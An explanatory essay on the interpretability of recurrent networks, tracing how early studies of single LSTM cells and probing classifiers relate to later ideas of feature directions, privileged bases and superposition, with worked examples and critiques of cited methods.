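# From Mixed-Meaning Cells in Recurrent Networks to Feature Directions and Dictionary Learning

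## Recurrent networks and the terms of the debate

A recurrent neural network processes a sequence one element at a time and carries a vector of numbers from each step to the next as its only record of what came before. *Long Short-Term Memory* (Hochreiter and Schmidhuber, 1997) introduced the best-known design of this kind, the LSTM, which was a standard choice for modelling text by the mid-2010s. Transformers, which use the whole preceding text through a mechanism called attention, have since replaced LSTMs in large language models.

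When a network reads text, it has to store facts about that text, such as whether a quotation is still open or whether the subject of the sentence was plural. If it stores a fact in a single unit, which is one number in its internal vector, a researcher can read the fact from that number alone. If it stores the fact as a direction in the space of possible vectors, which is a weighted combination of many numbers, no single number is enough to show it. Some facts may be stored in neither way.

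Researchers who studied trained LSTMs between 2015 and 2019 often started by looking at individual units. Later researchers studying transformers mostly look for directions in activation space, and they explain units that mix several meanings with a hypothesis called superposition. The two bodies of work look similar, but testing whether the later one developed from the earlier one requires exact terms, because a unit can be "mixed" for more than one reason.

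### Predicting the next character

A language model outputs a probability for every symbol that could come next. Karpathy, Johnson and Fei-Fei (2015), in *Visualizing and Understanding Recurrent Networks*, used single characters as symbols and trained networks on *War and Peace*, which has 87 distinct characters, and on the source code of the Linux kernel, which has 101. Each character enters the network as a vector with a 1 in that character's position and 0 everywhere else. The network updates its internal vector, a matrix converts that vector into one score per character, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities that sum to one. Training adjusts the weights to raise the probability of the character that came next in the text. Word-level models do the same with a much larger vocabulary.

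The training data contain no labels for quotations or grammar. But a network that has no record of an open bracket will give too little probability to the closing bracket, so training favours any internal record that prevents this error.

The simplest recurrent network computes its new vector as `tanh(W[x_t, h_(t-1)])`. A matrix `W` mixes the current input with the previous vector, and tanh squashes each resulting number to between −1 and 1. Such networks learn long-range dependencies badly because training sends an error signal backwards through time, and each step multiplies that signal by a weight and by the slope of the squashing function. For the logistic squashing function, the slope never exceeds 0.25, so, as Hochreiter and Schmidhuber showed, the signal tends to vanish when the weights are below 4.0 in size. A more important problem for interpretation is that the matrix can rotate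 or reflect the vector at every step, which *Persistent Hidden States and Nonlinear Transformation for Long Short-Term Memory* (2018) points out could change what each dimension stands for as the sequence goes on.

### The LSTM update

An LSTM carries two vectors. The cell state `c_t` is the memory, and the hidden state `h_t` is the part of the memory that the rest of the network can see. They change as follows:

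```
c_t = f * c_(t-1) + i * g
h_t = o * tanh(c_t)
```

The asterisk means elementwise multiplication, which multiplies the numbers at matching positions in two vectors. At each step, the network computes `f`, `i`, `o` and `g` from the current input and the previous hidden state. The first three are gates, with values between 0 and 1, and `g` is a vector of candidate values between −1 and 1. *A Critical Review of Recurrent Neural Networks for Sequence Learning* (2015) explains that a gate cuts off the flow at zero and lets everything through at one. The forget gate `f` sets how much of the old memory is kept, the input gate `i` sets how much of the candidate is added, and the output gate `o` sets how much of the squashed memory appears in the hidden state. Each coordinate of `c_t`, usually called a cell, has its own value for each gate.

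The 1997 design had no forget gate. Each cell fed back into itself with a fixed weight of 1.0, so a stored value stayed the same until something new arrived. Gers, Schmidhuber and Cummins (2000) added the forget gate in *Learning to Forget* because, on a continuous stream of input without marked endings, the state could grow indefinitely and the network could eventually break down. *LSTM: A Search Space Odyssey* (Greff, Srivastava and colleagues, 2015) compared the standard design with eight variants over 5,400 training runs on speech, handwriting and music. It found that the most critical components were the forget gate and the output squashing function, both of which act on each coordinate separately.

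Karpathy and colleagues remark that it is easy to write down weights for a cell that tracks quotations. In one solution, the cell holds 0 outside a quotation and 1 inside. On an ordinary character, the forget gate is at 1 and the input gate at 0, so the value persists. On a quotation mark, the forget gate drops to 0 and clears the cell. The input gate opens on that mark only if the previous hidden state shows that the cell held 0, so an opening mark writes a 1 and a closing mark leaves a 0. An LSTM can therefore keep a fact in one cell indefinitely, though whether training finds such a solution is an empirical question.

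### Why the coordinates of an LSTM are special

*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) argues that the transformer's residual stream, the running vector to which each layer adds its output, has no *privileged basis*. A privileged basis is a coordinate system that the architecture makes special, so that features have a reason to line up with single coordinates. Layers read from the stream through one matrix and write to it through another. Building a rotation into every writing matrix and its inverse into every reading matrix rotates the stream but leaves what the model computes unchanged, setting aside a small complication from layer normalisation. Since this works for any rotation, the individual coordinates are arbitrary, and there is no reason to expect one of them to mean anything.

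The same manoeuvre fails in an LSTM. For a two-cell memory of (1, 0), applying tanh and then rotating by 45° gives about (0.54, 0.54), while rotating first gives about (0.61, 0.61). No change to the neighbouring weights can correct this for all inputs, because tanh is applied between them. The gates cause the same problem. A forget gate can clear the first cell and keep the second, but after a rotation it would have to clear a mixture of the two, which an elementwise product cannot do.

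One can still reorder the cells, as long as their gates move with them, and flip a cell's sign if every weight that reads it flips too, since tanh(−x) = −tanh(x). A cell's sign therefore has no meaning by itself, so one trained network may mark a quotation with +1 and another with −1. *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks* (Theiss, Saxe and colleagues, 2026) catalogues such symmetries for networks with a single hidden layer. They include reordering, sign flips, rescaling and several kinds of redundancy among units, but no general rotation. The paper does not cover recurrent networks, but elementwise nonlinearities block rotation there too.

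The standard LSTM also lacks the rotation from step to step that a simple recurrent network can perform, because each cell's old value passes directly only into its own new value. Velici and Prügel-Bennett (2021), in *RotLSTM*, built a variant that rotates the memory with learned matrices, so a stored property can drift from one coordinate to another. In preliminary tests, they reported better results than LSTM baselines on some question-answering tasks. An older and more common modification, which Greff and colleagues describe and credit to Sak and colleagues, passes the LSTM's output through a linear projection before anything else reads it. Matrices then both write and read the projected vector, so its coordinates are as arbitrary as those of the residual stream. The cell state behind it keeps its privileged basis, so it matters which of the two vectors a researcher inspected.

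In 2021 Elhage and colleagues traced the transformer's residual stream back to LSTMs and to highway networks, another early design from Schmidhuber's group. The residual stream and the LSTM memory both keep a running sum, but only the LSTM gates its sum coordinate by coordinate.

All this concerns what the architecture allows, and the evidence from trained networks is mixed. *On Privileged and Convergent Bases in Neural Network Representations* (2023) reports an experiment that applied a random rotation before the nonlinearity in image classifiers and then retrained them. Retraining could not undo the rotation, and accuracy dropped significantly, so these networks' performance depended on the neuron basis. However, networks trained from different random starts did not converge on a common basis, so a privileged basis does not determine which unit, or which mixture of units, performs which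 function.

Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023), in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, found that a few coordinates of the residual stream held extreme values, although theory predicts that none should be special. In a model of 200 million parameters, each layer typically had 20 to 60 such coordinates out of 1,280. They ruled out layer normalisation and rounding errors as causes and provisionally attributed the extreme values to Adam, the training algorithm, which scales its updates separately for each coordinate. Models trained with random rotations between the stream and the layers performed essentially as well, so transformers do not need these special coordinates.

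A privileged basis makes features more likely to align with units, but it "doesn't guarantee that features will be basis-aligned" (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022, *Toy Models of Superposition*).

### Units, directions and features

A *unit*, or neuron, is one coordinate of a network's activation vector, the list of numbers that a layer produces for a given input. In an LSTM, a unit can belong to the hidden state or the cell state, and a "cell" is a unit of the cell state. A *direction* is a weighted combination of units. A single unit is the special case in which only one weight is nonzero, so a claim that one unit encodes a fact is also a claim that a specific direction encodes it.

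A *feature* is a property of the input that the network represents, such as "inside a quotation". It is the most loosely defined of these terms. In 2022, Elhage and colleagues considered three working definitions without committing to any. The one they had in mind as they wrote was roughly a property that would have its own neuron in a sufficiently large network. Most of the later literature also assumes the linear representation hypothesis. In *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026) define this as the claim that the activation vector for an input is approximately a sum of feature directions, each multiplied by the value of its feature on that input.

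A *polysemantic* unit responds to several unrelated features. The term describes an observation and implies no cause. A *distributed encoding* spreads information over many units, so no single unit is enough to read it. *LSTM model predicting outcome of strategic thinking task exhibits representations of level-k thinking* (2023) reports that a classifier could recover the level of strategic reasoning from the hidden state of a 50-unit LSTM, but that inspecting the 50 activations individually by eye revealed no order that matched the task variables. Inspection by eye is a weak test, and the paper leaves open whether the combination of units that carries the information is linear. If it is nonlinear, the information is distributed but not encoded along a direction.

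That possibility belongs under "neither" in the opening question, and it has a counterpart in transformers. *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (Engels, Michaud and colleagues, 2025) defines a feature as irreducibly multi-dimensional if it cannot be broken down into lower-dimensional features that are independent or never occur together. The usual example is the months of the year, which language models arrange in a circle. The circle lies in a plane, and no single direction in that plane captures the month.

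### A mixed unit without superposition

Consider a memory with two units and two features. When a quotation is open, the network adds (0.6, 0.8) to the memory. When the subject is plural, it adds (−0.8, 0.6). The units then take these values:

| Features present | Unit 1 | Unit 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 0 |
| Quotation only | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| Plural subject only | −0.8 | 0.6 |
| Both | −0.2 | 1.4 |

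Both units respond to both features. A researcher who collected the passages that most excite unit 2 would find quotations and plural subjects, and would call the unit polysemantic. But the two features' directions are orthogonal, because their inner product is 0.6 × (−0.8) + 0.8 × 0.6 = 0. Multiplying unit 1 by 0.6 and unit 2 by 0.8 and adding the results gives exactly 1 whenever a quotation is open and 0 otherwise, whatever the subject. The weights −0.8 and 0.6 recover the plural feature just as exactly. The network stores the two features in two dimensions without interference, but their directions are rotated away from the axes. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, make the same point with a rotation of 45°.

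An LSTM could store its features this way, but erasing one would be awkward. If both features are present and the quotation ends, the memory should go from (−0.2, 1.4) to (−0.8, 0.6). The forget gates cannot make this change, because unit 1's value would have to quadruple and a gate never exceeds 1. The network would have to use the input gate to subtract exactly (0.6, 0.8). If the quotation had its own unit, closing that unit's forget gate would erase it, whatever its size. Elementwise gates therefore make features easier to manage when each has its own unit, but training may or may not produce that alignment.

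In *superposition*, by contrast, the network represents more features than it has dimensions, so their directions must overlap. Prieto and colleagues' formal definition requires that every feature in the set overlap with another and that a single decoder still be able to recover each one to a stated accuracy. Shi and colleagues work through an example with three features in the same two-unit memory. The features' directions are 120° apart, so each pair has an inner product of −1/2. If one feature is active at strength 1, reading along the three directions gives 1, −1/2 and −1/2, and a decoder that sets negative numbers to zero recovers the input perfectly. If all three are equally active, they cancel to (0, 0), and no decoder can distinguish that case from one in which no feature is active. The arrangement therefore works only when features are rarely active together, which is the first part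 of the explanation for why training would produce it.

How much of a feature can be recovered also depends on the decoder. Shi and colleagues also put two features on one unit, pointing in opposite directions, each present independently with probability *p*. A decoder that zeroes negative values explains a share 1 − *p*/(1 − *p*) of each feature's variance, about 95 per cent when *p* is 0.05. The best linear decoder never explains more than half, however rare the features are. Researchers often look for features in a network by training a *probe*, a simple model that predicts a named property from activations. A poor score from a linear probe does not show that the property is missing.

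Superposition entails polysemantic units, because if a layer represents more features than it has units, at least one unit must respond to more than one feature. The converse is false, as the rotated pair shows, so a mixed LSTM cell is not by itself evidence of superposition. A rotation would explain equally well why the features a researcher has in mind do not line up with the cells.

Overlap between directions is better evidence than mixed cells, because a rotation leaves inner products unchanged, but it is not decisive either. Two directions 60° apart in a plane overlap, yet a linear readout can still separate them perfectly. To show that the memory of a 512-cell LSTM, the largest single-layer size that Karpathy and colleagues trained, represents more features than it has dimensions, researchers would need to identify more than 512 features, each recoverable from the cell state, rather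 than only list mixed cells.

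## What single LSTM cells appeared to track

In 2015, Karpathy and colleagues knew of nobody who had shown a cell that tracks quotations, or anything similar, in a network trained on real text, so they looked for one.

*Visualizing and Understanding Recurrent Networks* compares LSTMs with two other kinds of recurrent network, using one, two or three layers and training each network on one of two texts. The first text is *War and Peace*, with 3,258,246 characters of almost entirely plain English. The second is the Linux kernel's source files, shuffled and joined into one file of 6,206,996 characters. The single-layer LSTMs had 64, 128, 256 or 512 cells, or between about 50,000 and 1.3 million parameters, and the other networks were sized to match. The published cells came from the LSTM that best predicted each text, which had three layers for the novel and two for the code.

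As the network processes a text, the visualisation colours each character by one cell's value of tanh(c), from red at −1 to blue at +1. The colours therefore show what the cell stores even when the output gate blocks it from the output.

Some cells were easy to interpret when their activations were shown as colours. One started each line at a high value and fell with every character until the next line break. Another turned on inside quotation marks. In the Linux code, some cells turned on inside the parenthesis after an `if`, or inside strings and comments, and one grew stronger as the code became more deeply indented. The line-length and indentation cells varied by degree rather than turning on and off.

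### Holding a value beyond the training window

Training propagated errors back through at most 100 characters, but the quotation cell held its state for about 230. Karpathy and colleagues suggest that such cells develop on shorter patterns and then generalise to longer ones. This is plausible because a cell that keeps its value on every ordinary character does the same thing on the 20th character of a quotation as on the 200th.

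The cell seems to have held its state longest, for about 230 characters, outside quotation marks, where it was off. In the printed passage, which Browne (2017) reproduced in a redrawing of the figure, the longer of the two quotations runs to about 146 characters and the narration after it to about 230. Both stretches exceed 100 characters, so the point about generalisation still holds. But staying off for 230 characters takes little memory if off is the cell's resting value.

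Karpathy and colleagues also measured the gates across the whole network, rather than only in chosen examples. They called a gate right-saturated when its value was above 0.9 and left-saturated when it was below 0.1, and calculated how often each gate was in each state on test text. Several forget gates were right-saturated almost all the time, which makes their cells nearly perfect integrators that add up what arrives and forget very little. No forget gate was consistently left-saturated, so no cell discarded its past at every step. No output gate kept its cell permanently visible or hidden. Gates in the first layer saturated much less than those in higher layers, a finding the researchers struggled to explain.

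These statistics describe how long cells keep values, but not what the values represent. The 0.9 cut-off is also too low to identify cells that could hold a value as long as the quotation cell did. A forget gate constantly at 0.9 leaves about 35 per cent of a stored value after ten characters and practically nothing after 230. Keeping four-fifths of the value for 230 characters requires a forget gate of about 0.999, unless the input gate keeps replenishing it.

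The networks' predictions give separate evidence that they retained long-range information. Karpathy and colleagues compared the LSTM with a 20-gram model, which predicts each character from the 20 before it. On closing braces in the Linux code, the LSTM was only slightly better when the opening brace lay within 20 characters. Its advantage grew with distance up to about 60 characters, then slowly shrank. In the novel, the LSTM had a clear advantage on line breaks, which come about every 70 characters, and Karpathy and colleagues noted that the line-length cell looks well suited to predicting them. However, the comparison tests the whole network, and nobody removed that cell to see whether the advantage depended on it.

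### The 5 per cent estimate

The paper shows that several interpretable cells exist but gives no figure for how common they are. Karpathy (2015) gave one in a blog post, *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Recurrent Neural Networks*, where he wrote that a large portion of cells did nothing interpretable, while "about 5%" had learned interesting and interpretable algorithms. He did not say how many cells he had looked at or how he decided which ones to count. CS231n's *RNNs & LSTMs*, a set of notes on his 2016 Stanford lecture, describes going through the cells manually and finding that most looked random, while 5% showed something interesting.

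So the 5 per cent is an estimate made by eye. In a layer of 512 cells, it would come to about 26. It could be too low, because someone scanning coloured text can easily miss a cell that follows a grammatical property for three words at a time, even if they easily notice one that stays blue for a whole quotation. It could also be too high, because anyone who looks through hundreds of cells for any pattern at all will find some that match by luck.

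The estimate also doesn't mean that the other 95 per cent of cells were idle. Someone checking one unit at a time would also have dismissed both units of the rotated two-unit memory described earlier.

Karpathy's post also shows four units from a network trained on Wikipedia. He said he picked them because they looked interesting, and that many others did not. One was active inside web addresses. Another came on inside the double square brackets that mark a link, but only after the second bracket, and he guessed that a different unit was counting the brackets. A third changed steadily from the start of a link to its end, and the last switched off after the first "w" of "www". He called many of his conclusions "slightly hand-wavy", because the hidden state is a large and mostly distributed representation. These four displays show the hidden state, after the output gate, whereas the paper's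 figure shows the cell's memory before that gate.

### Starting from a phrase instead of a cell

Colouring cells one by one leaves the reader to think of a pattern that fits each cell. In *Visual Analysis of Hidden State Dynamics in Recurrent Neural Networks*, Strobelt, Gehrmann and colleagues (2016) introduced LSTMVis, an interactive tool that lets the user start with a pattern and look for cells that fit it.

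LSTMVis draws each unit's value as a line above the words of a text. The user selects a phrase and sets a threshold, and the tool finds the units that are on, meaning at or above the threshold, for the whole phrase. The user can also require these units to be off at the word just before or after the phrase, which removes units that are on most of the time. The tool then searches the rest of the data for stretches of text where as many of the selected units as possible stay on. It breaks ties in favour of stretches where fewer other units are on, and shows the 50 best matches. Users can overlay labels such as parts of speech to see what the matches have in common.

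Strobelt and colleagues used their tool on a word-level LSTM with two layers and 650 hidden units, trained on *Wall Street Journal* text. When they selected "a very marked improvement", it returned only other noun phrases, which began with different words. When they selected "has invited", it returned verb phrases. Outside the tool, they recorded which units were on for every noun phrase and verb phrase in a labelled part of the data. They then projected these on/off patterns onto their main directions of variation, and the two kinds of phrase separated. They did not check how well the words alone would have separated the phrases, so the network may have been recording typical noun-phrase words rather than anything about the phrases themselves.

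Strobelt and colleagues found that single units in text models were rarely meaningful, with a few exceptions for quotation marks, brackets and commas. Karpathy and colleagues had found some of the same exceptions. Single units were more often meaningful in a network trained on 219,000 chords from pop and rock songs, where some stayed active from the start of a standard progression until it resolved. Strobelt and colleagues suggest this is because chord sequences have more regular long-term structure than text.

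LSTMVis counts a unit as on only when its value is high, so it would never select a cell that marks quotations by going to −1. The threshold also discards the exact value, which matters for a cell like the line-length counter. And because the tool ranks its matches, it will find a top 50 for almost any phrase, even if the selected units are unrelated. Strobelt and colleagues say that LSTMVis "cannot confirm or deny" a hypothesis and is meant to supply clues for further tests.

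### Coherent examples from random directions

Neither group checked how often a meaningless choice of units would have looked meaningful. Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021), in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, ran this check on BERT, a transformer that turns text into vectors. They used 624,712 sentences from four collections: Quora questions, two sets of Wikipedia text, and novels. For each sentence, they recorded the 768 numbers that BERT's final layer produces for a marker representing the whole sentence, and treated each number as a neuron.

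They then made lists of ten sentences. Each list held either the sentences that most activated one neuron, the sentences furthest along a random direction, or sentences drawn at random. Two annotators looked for a shared property in each list, without knowing whether its sentences were top-activating or random.

| How the ten sentences were chosen | Lists | Both annotators saw a pattern | Annotators disagreed | Average number of sentences fitting a pattern |
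|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest for one neuron | 25 | 80% | 8% | 6.8 |
| Highest along a random direction | 33 | 82% | 18% | 6.9 |
| At random | 29 | 14% | 38% | 5.1 |

Random directions looked about as meaningful as neurons. The patterns also changed from one text collection to another. On Quora, the top sentences for neuron 221 were questions about the meaning of songs. On one of the Wikipedia sets they described historical events with dates, and in the novels they described people taking objects out of bags and pockets. The neurons averaged 2.5 different patterns across the four collections.

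Bolukbasi and colleagues attribute the effect mainly to BERT placing similar sentences close together. The ten sentences furthest out in any direction are likely to be near one another, and therefore similar. The four collections also occupy different regions of the space, so the sentences furthest out in a given direction differ between collections. Differences between annotators contributed too, with averages ranging from 0.56 to 1.6 patterns per direction they viewed.

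This is a serious problem for anyone who interprets a unit from its top examples, but much less so for a cell that switches on and off with quotation marks throughout a text. A top-ten list shows only the extreme end of a unit's range, here ten sentences out of at least 58,000, whereas a coloured text shows the cell's value at every character, including where it should be off. If a cell came on for some quotations and many other things, its top-ten list could still contain only quotations, but a page of coloured text would show the other activations too.

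Bolukbasi and colleagues also ran a test that used the full range of activations, with a more encouraging result. They sorted the sentences in each collection into five equal groups by a neuron's activation and counted how often each of 915 common words appeared in each group. For 1.9 per cent of neuron-word pairs, the word's frequency rose or fell steadily across the groups in all four collections. Chance alone would produce such a trend for 1.7 per cent of pairs in a single collection, but for fewer than one in ten million in all four if the collections were independent. So some directions in BERT do have a consistent meaning, even though top-ten lists are a poor way to find them.

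The architecture also matters, because BERT's neurons in this experiment are coordinates of the residual stream, so there was little reason to expect them, unlike LSTM cells, to do better than random directions. A random direction in a 512-cell memory would also be unlikely to behave like a quotation cell. Its inner product with any given direction is typically about 1/√512, or 0.04, so it would carry the quotation signal at about 4 per cent of full strength, mixed with everything else in the memory. Karpathy and colleagues could have tested this by colouring the same text with random combinations of cells, but they reported no such test.

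Karpathy and colleagues displayed each network's cells on the kind of text it had learned from. In *War and Peace*, quotation marks mostly enclose speech, so a cell that tracks speech would look almost the same as one that tracks the marks. A title in quotation marks or a quotation inside another quotation could tell them apart. The passage printed for the quotation cell contains only two quotations, both speech, and the paper describes such cells as working "reliably" without showing the text that this claim rests on.

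A short program can label almost every character of a novel as inside or outside a quotation, so it would have been easy to score how well each cell in the network predicts that label. These scores would have made the 5 per cent figure a measurement, at least for quotations, and shown whether one cell tracked them or many did.

A perfect score would not show that the network uses the cell. If several cells carry the same information, the network may use the others, and erasing the cell that looks clear in the figure might change nothing. The same question arose in 2017 about a single LSTM unit that tracked the sentiment of product reviews. Answering it requires changing the unit's value and measuring the effect on the output.

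## How information was spread across recurrent units

Colouring a text by one cell's value can reveal a cell that tracks quotations, but not how a network spreads a piece of information across many cells. From 2016, several groups used statistics covering every unit in a network. Some measured how each unit responds to each word, while others trained classifiers on the activations and checked which units the classifiers relied on.

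### Many units per word, many words per unit

Ming, Cao and colleagues (2017) reported in *Understanding Hidden Memories of Recurrent Neural Networks* that each word generally changes almost every hidden unit, and that one unit may respond strongly to a set of words. They called this a many-to-many relationship and built a tool, RNNVis, to make it easier to understand.

RNNVis calculates how much each word changes each unit. For an LSTM, this is the change in the cell state when the network reads the word, `c_t − c_(t-1)`. The same word causes different changes in different contexts, so the tool averages over all the word's occurrences. This gives an *expected response*, one positive or negative number for each pair of word and unit. RNNVis then uses the words with the largest responses, ignoring sign, to explain each unit.

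The next step links every word to every unit and weights each link by the unit's expected response to the word. An algorithm called spectral co-clustering then groups the words and units simultaneously, so that strongly linked words and units tend to end up in matching groups.

Ming and colleagues applied the tool to several networks trained on the Penn Treebank, a standard collection of English text. One was an LSTM with 200 cells per layer, divided into ten clusters. One group of words contained prepositions such as "with" and "for", and another contained modal verbs such as "would". A third contained adjectives, determiners and possessive pronouns, all of which modify the noun that follows. The prepositions had strong links to two separate groups of cells. Cells 48 and 123 both responded to "buy" and "sell", but with opposite signs.

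The averaging hides responses that depend on context. Suppose a cell goes from 0 to 1 at an opening quotation mark and back to 0 at the closing one, in a text that uses the same character for both. Its changes are +1 and −1, so its expected response to quotation marks is about zero, and RNNVis would not link it to them even though it tracks quotations perfectly. The clustering also puts each unit in exactly one group, so if a unit has two unrelated meanings, only the links between groups can show the second one.

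How widely information was spread also depended on the architecture. A simple recurrent network with 600 units per layer responded to words much more strongly, and in more of its units, than an LSTM of the same size. This fits the LSTM's design, in which gates can leave individual cells unchanged.

### Selective units and whole-vector decoding

Qian, Qiu and Huang (2016), in *Analyzing Linguistic Knowledge in Sequential Model of Sentence*, had looked for grammatical properties in much smaller LSTMs with 64 units, trained on up to 16 languages. In their English model, hidden unit 30 responded strongly to determiners such as "a", even when they shuffled the sentence's words, so it was responding to the word rather than its position. Unit 35 depended on context. It was active when a preposition introduced a noun phrase, as in "lives in the central area", but not when the preposition belonged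 to the verb, as in "check it in". They found no interpretable pattern in other units.

To measure how much the network encoded, Qian and colleagues analysed all 64 units together instead of one at a time. They trained a classifier on 90 per cent of the words to predict a label, such as the word's part of speech or grammatical case, and tested it on the rest. They did this separately for the hidden state, the cell state and each gate. The input and forget gates gave the best predictions and the cell state the worst, so they concluded that gates encode more linguistic knowledge than memory cells.

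The classifiers may simply have recovered information that was already in the input, rather than something the LSTM had derived. The labels described the current word, and the network computes its gates directly from that word, whereas its memory also holds information about earlier words. The networks also started from pretrained word vectors, which already placed words with similar grammatical functions near one another. Because the decoding always used all 64 units, it doesn't show how much of the information about determiners was in unit 30.

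In *Why Neural Translations are the Right Length*, Shi, Knight and Yuret (2016) found that a collection of hidden units had learned to control the length of machine translation output.

### Ranking neurons by a classifier's weights

Dalvi, Durrani and colleagues (2018), in *What Is One Grain of Sand in the Desert?*, compared small sets of neurons with the full vector. They studied LSTM language models and the LSTM encoders of translation systems, each with about 2,000 neurons. For every word in 20,000 sentences, they recorded all the activations and trained a linear classifier to predict the word's label. A penalty pushed many of the classifier's weights towards zero but still allowed weight to be spread across groups of correlated neurons. They ranked the neurons by the absolute size of their weights.

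They tested the ranking in two ways. They kept only the top or bottom 10 per cent of neurons, set the rest to zero and ran the existing classifier again. They also trained a new classifier on those 10 per cent alone. For English parts of speech, the accuracies were:

| Neurons available to the classifier | Translation encoder | Language model |
|---|---|---|
| All | 93.5% | 92.9% |
| Top 10%, same classifier | 69.8% | 54.2% |
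| Bottom 10%, same classifier | 15.8% | 18.4% |
| Top 10%, new classifier | 89.1% | 85.8% |
| Bottom 10%, new classifier | 80.6% | 62.4% |

The gap between top and bottom neurons with the same classifier is weak evidence about the network, because the ranking put the largest weights first and removing them was bound to damage that classifier most. The new classifiers are better evidence. In the translation encoder, a new classifier using only the 200 or so lowest-ranked neurons still labeled four words in five correctly. Dalvi and colleagues concluded that the information is spread across the neurons, but unevenly, with more in the top ones.

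However, a baseline that gives each word its most frequent tag, without any neural network, reached 91.6 per cent. The classifier that used all the neurons scored less than two points higher, and every classifier restricted to 10 per cent of the neurons scored below the baseline. In two of the twelve comparisons across languages and tasks, even the classifier with all the neurons did. These classifiers could therefore be relying mostly on the identity of the word.

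Dalvi and colleagues also counted the neurons that made up the top quarter of the total weight for each label. There were several dozen for nouns, verbs and adjectives, fewer than ten for the end of a sentence, and only a couple for months of the year. The researchers describe the parts of speech as distributed and the other two properties as focused. But there are only twelve months and thousands of nouns, so the difference may reflect how many words a label covers rather than how the network stores grammatical categories.

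Some neurons served several labels. A few were common to all forms of adjective, which Dalvi and colleagues took as a sign that the network recognises a hierarchy of properties. Neuron 1902 was strongly positive on present-tense verbs in the third person singular and strongly negative on past-tense verbs. Nine of the ten words that most activated neuron 1925 were months, so Dalvi and colleagues labelled it a month neuron, but the tenth was "presidential". We can't tell from a list of ten words whether such a word reflects a second meaning or just noise.

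Their other method needed no labels. They trained the same kind of model three times on different data and ranked each neuron by its highest correlation with any single neuron in another model. Several of the top neurons tracked a word's position in the sentence, and others responded to conjunctions, determiners or punctuation. This is evidence that training sometimes puts the same property on a single unit in different networks, which would be unlikely if the memory were randomly rotated. Because the evidence covers only the top-ranked neurons, it does not show that the networks shared a whole coordinate system.

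### Diagnostic classifiers

Hupkes, Veldhoen and Zuidema (2017), in *Visualisation and 'Diagnostic Classifiers' Reveal how Recurrent and Recursive Neural Networks Process Hierarchical Structure*, gave a general reason to stop inspecting units one by one. They wrote that visual methods miss operations spread over several cells and "cells that encode multiple features at the same time". The quoted phrase is the clearest description of mixed-meaning units in these recurrent-network studies.

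Hupkes and colleagues trained a gated recurrent unit (GRU) network with only 15 units to evaluate arithmetic expressions such as "(5 − ((2 − 3) + 7))", one symbol at a time. A GRU is a relative of the LSTM that carries a single vector and, like the LSTM, gates it coordinate by coordinate. Two units changed sharply when the network had to switch between adding and subtracting. Another seemed to respond to minus signs but appeared to have other functions too. Even with so few units, the researchers could not draw firm conclusions from looking at them.

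They instead worked out what the network would have to store under each of two methods. The first finishes each bracket before combining it with the rest, so after reading the 3 in the example, the network would store −1, the value of the inner bracket so far. The second keeps a running total for the whole expression, so the network would store 5 − (2 − 3) = 6. For each method, they trained a linear *diagnostic classifier* to predict the required number from all 15 units at every step. On 5,000 expressions with nine numbers each, the predictions had a correlation of 0.95 with the running total but only 0.52 with the bracket-by-bracket values.

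The network therefore appeared to keep something close to a running total, although no one had identified a unit that held it. But the predicted total changed gradually where the true total jumped, and it was much less accurate on expressions whose brackets nested to the right.

Giulianelli, Harding and colleagues (2018) applied this method to English in *Under the Hood*. They studied subject–verb agreement in an existing LSTM language model with two layers of 650 units. In "the average of estimates puts", the network must retain the singular number of "average" despite the plural "estimates", a distracting noun called an *attractor*. They trained classifiers to predict the verb's number, singular or plural, from the network's state at each word.

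The second layer's cell state gave the best results, averaging 91 per cent accuracy on sentences where the language model preferred the correct verb and 65 per cent where it preferred the wrong one. The gates did slightly worse, the reverse of what Qian and colleagues had found. The difference comes from the tasks. A verb's number is a better test of memory because it depends on a noun that the network read several words earlier.

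Giulianelli and colleagues then trained a separate classifier at each position from the subject to the verb, and tested every classifier at every position. Classifiers trained on the words in between could largely replace one another, while those trained at the subject or at the verb generalised poorly. If the network stored number in the same way throughout, a classifier trained at the subject should also have worked at later words. They concluded that the network represents number in at least two ways, a short-term form around the subject and a longer-lasting one afterwards.

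An LSTM cell keeps its value while its forget gate stays open, so if the form of the information changes, the network has written it again, probably into a different combination of cells. But the classifier at the subject may also have learned a different property. It can succeed there by detecting whether the current word is a plural noun, which doesn't help once the network reads the next word.

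In sentences that the model got wrong, the classifier's accuracy fell below chance after the attractor. The attractor always had the opposite number from the subject, so the network had most likely replaced the subject's number with the attractor's. Giulianelli and colleagues concluded instead that the state no longer contained information about number, but in that case a classifier with two possible answers would be right about half the time, not reliably less.

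### What a probe reads and what the network uses

Both kinds of study depend on a probe, and a probe can find information that the network does not use. One of the two GRU units that tracked the switch between adding and subtracting had almost no weight in the output layer. It might still have affected other units at later steps, but its activations alone could not show whether it did.

*Can LSTM Learn to Capture Agreement?* (2018) found a similar gap in a network that predicted the suffixes of Basque words. Classifiers could recover much of the grammatical information needed for the right suffix even when the network predicted the wrong one. The classifiers had two hidden layers, so they may have computed relationships that the network had not.

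Antverg and Belinkov (2021), in *On the Pitfalls of Analyzing Individual Neurons in Language Models*, examined both this problem and the ranking of neurons. They studied transformers with 768 neurons per layer, mainly multilingual BERT, and 156 combinations of language, grammatical property and layer. They compared three rankings. The first adapted the method of Dalvi and colleagues. The second added neurons one at a time according to how much each improved a Gaussian classifier, which assumes that every neuron's values follow a bell curve. The third, called Probeless, used no classifier and ranked neurons by how much their average value differed between, for example, singular and plural words.

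Earlier studies had evaluated each ranking of neurons with the same classifier that produced it. Antverg and Belinkov tested each ranking with both a linear and a Gaussian classifier, and added reversed and random rankings for comparison. Only about half of the 156 cases showed the expected order, in which every proper ranking beat every random one and the reversed rankings came last. In many of the others, the Gaussian classifier using neurons from a random or even reversed ranking beat the linear classifier using the top neurons from its own ranking. A good classifier can therefore score well even with poorly chosen neurons.

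Part of the Gaussian classifier's advantage came from memorising words. Antverg and Belinkov tested for this with a control task that gives each word a random label. A classifier that also learns these labels well can score highly without using any grammatical information. The Gaussian classifier did worse than the linear one on this measure when it used more than a certain number of neurons. Neither Qian and colleagues nor Dalvi and colleagues reported such a control, although the most-frequent-tag baseline points to the same problem.

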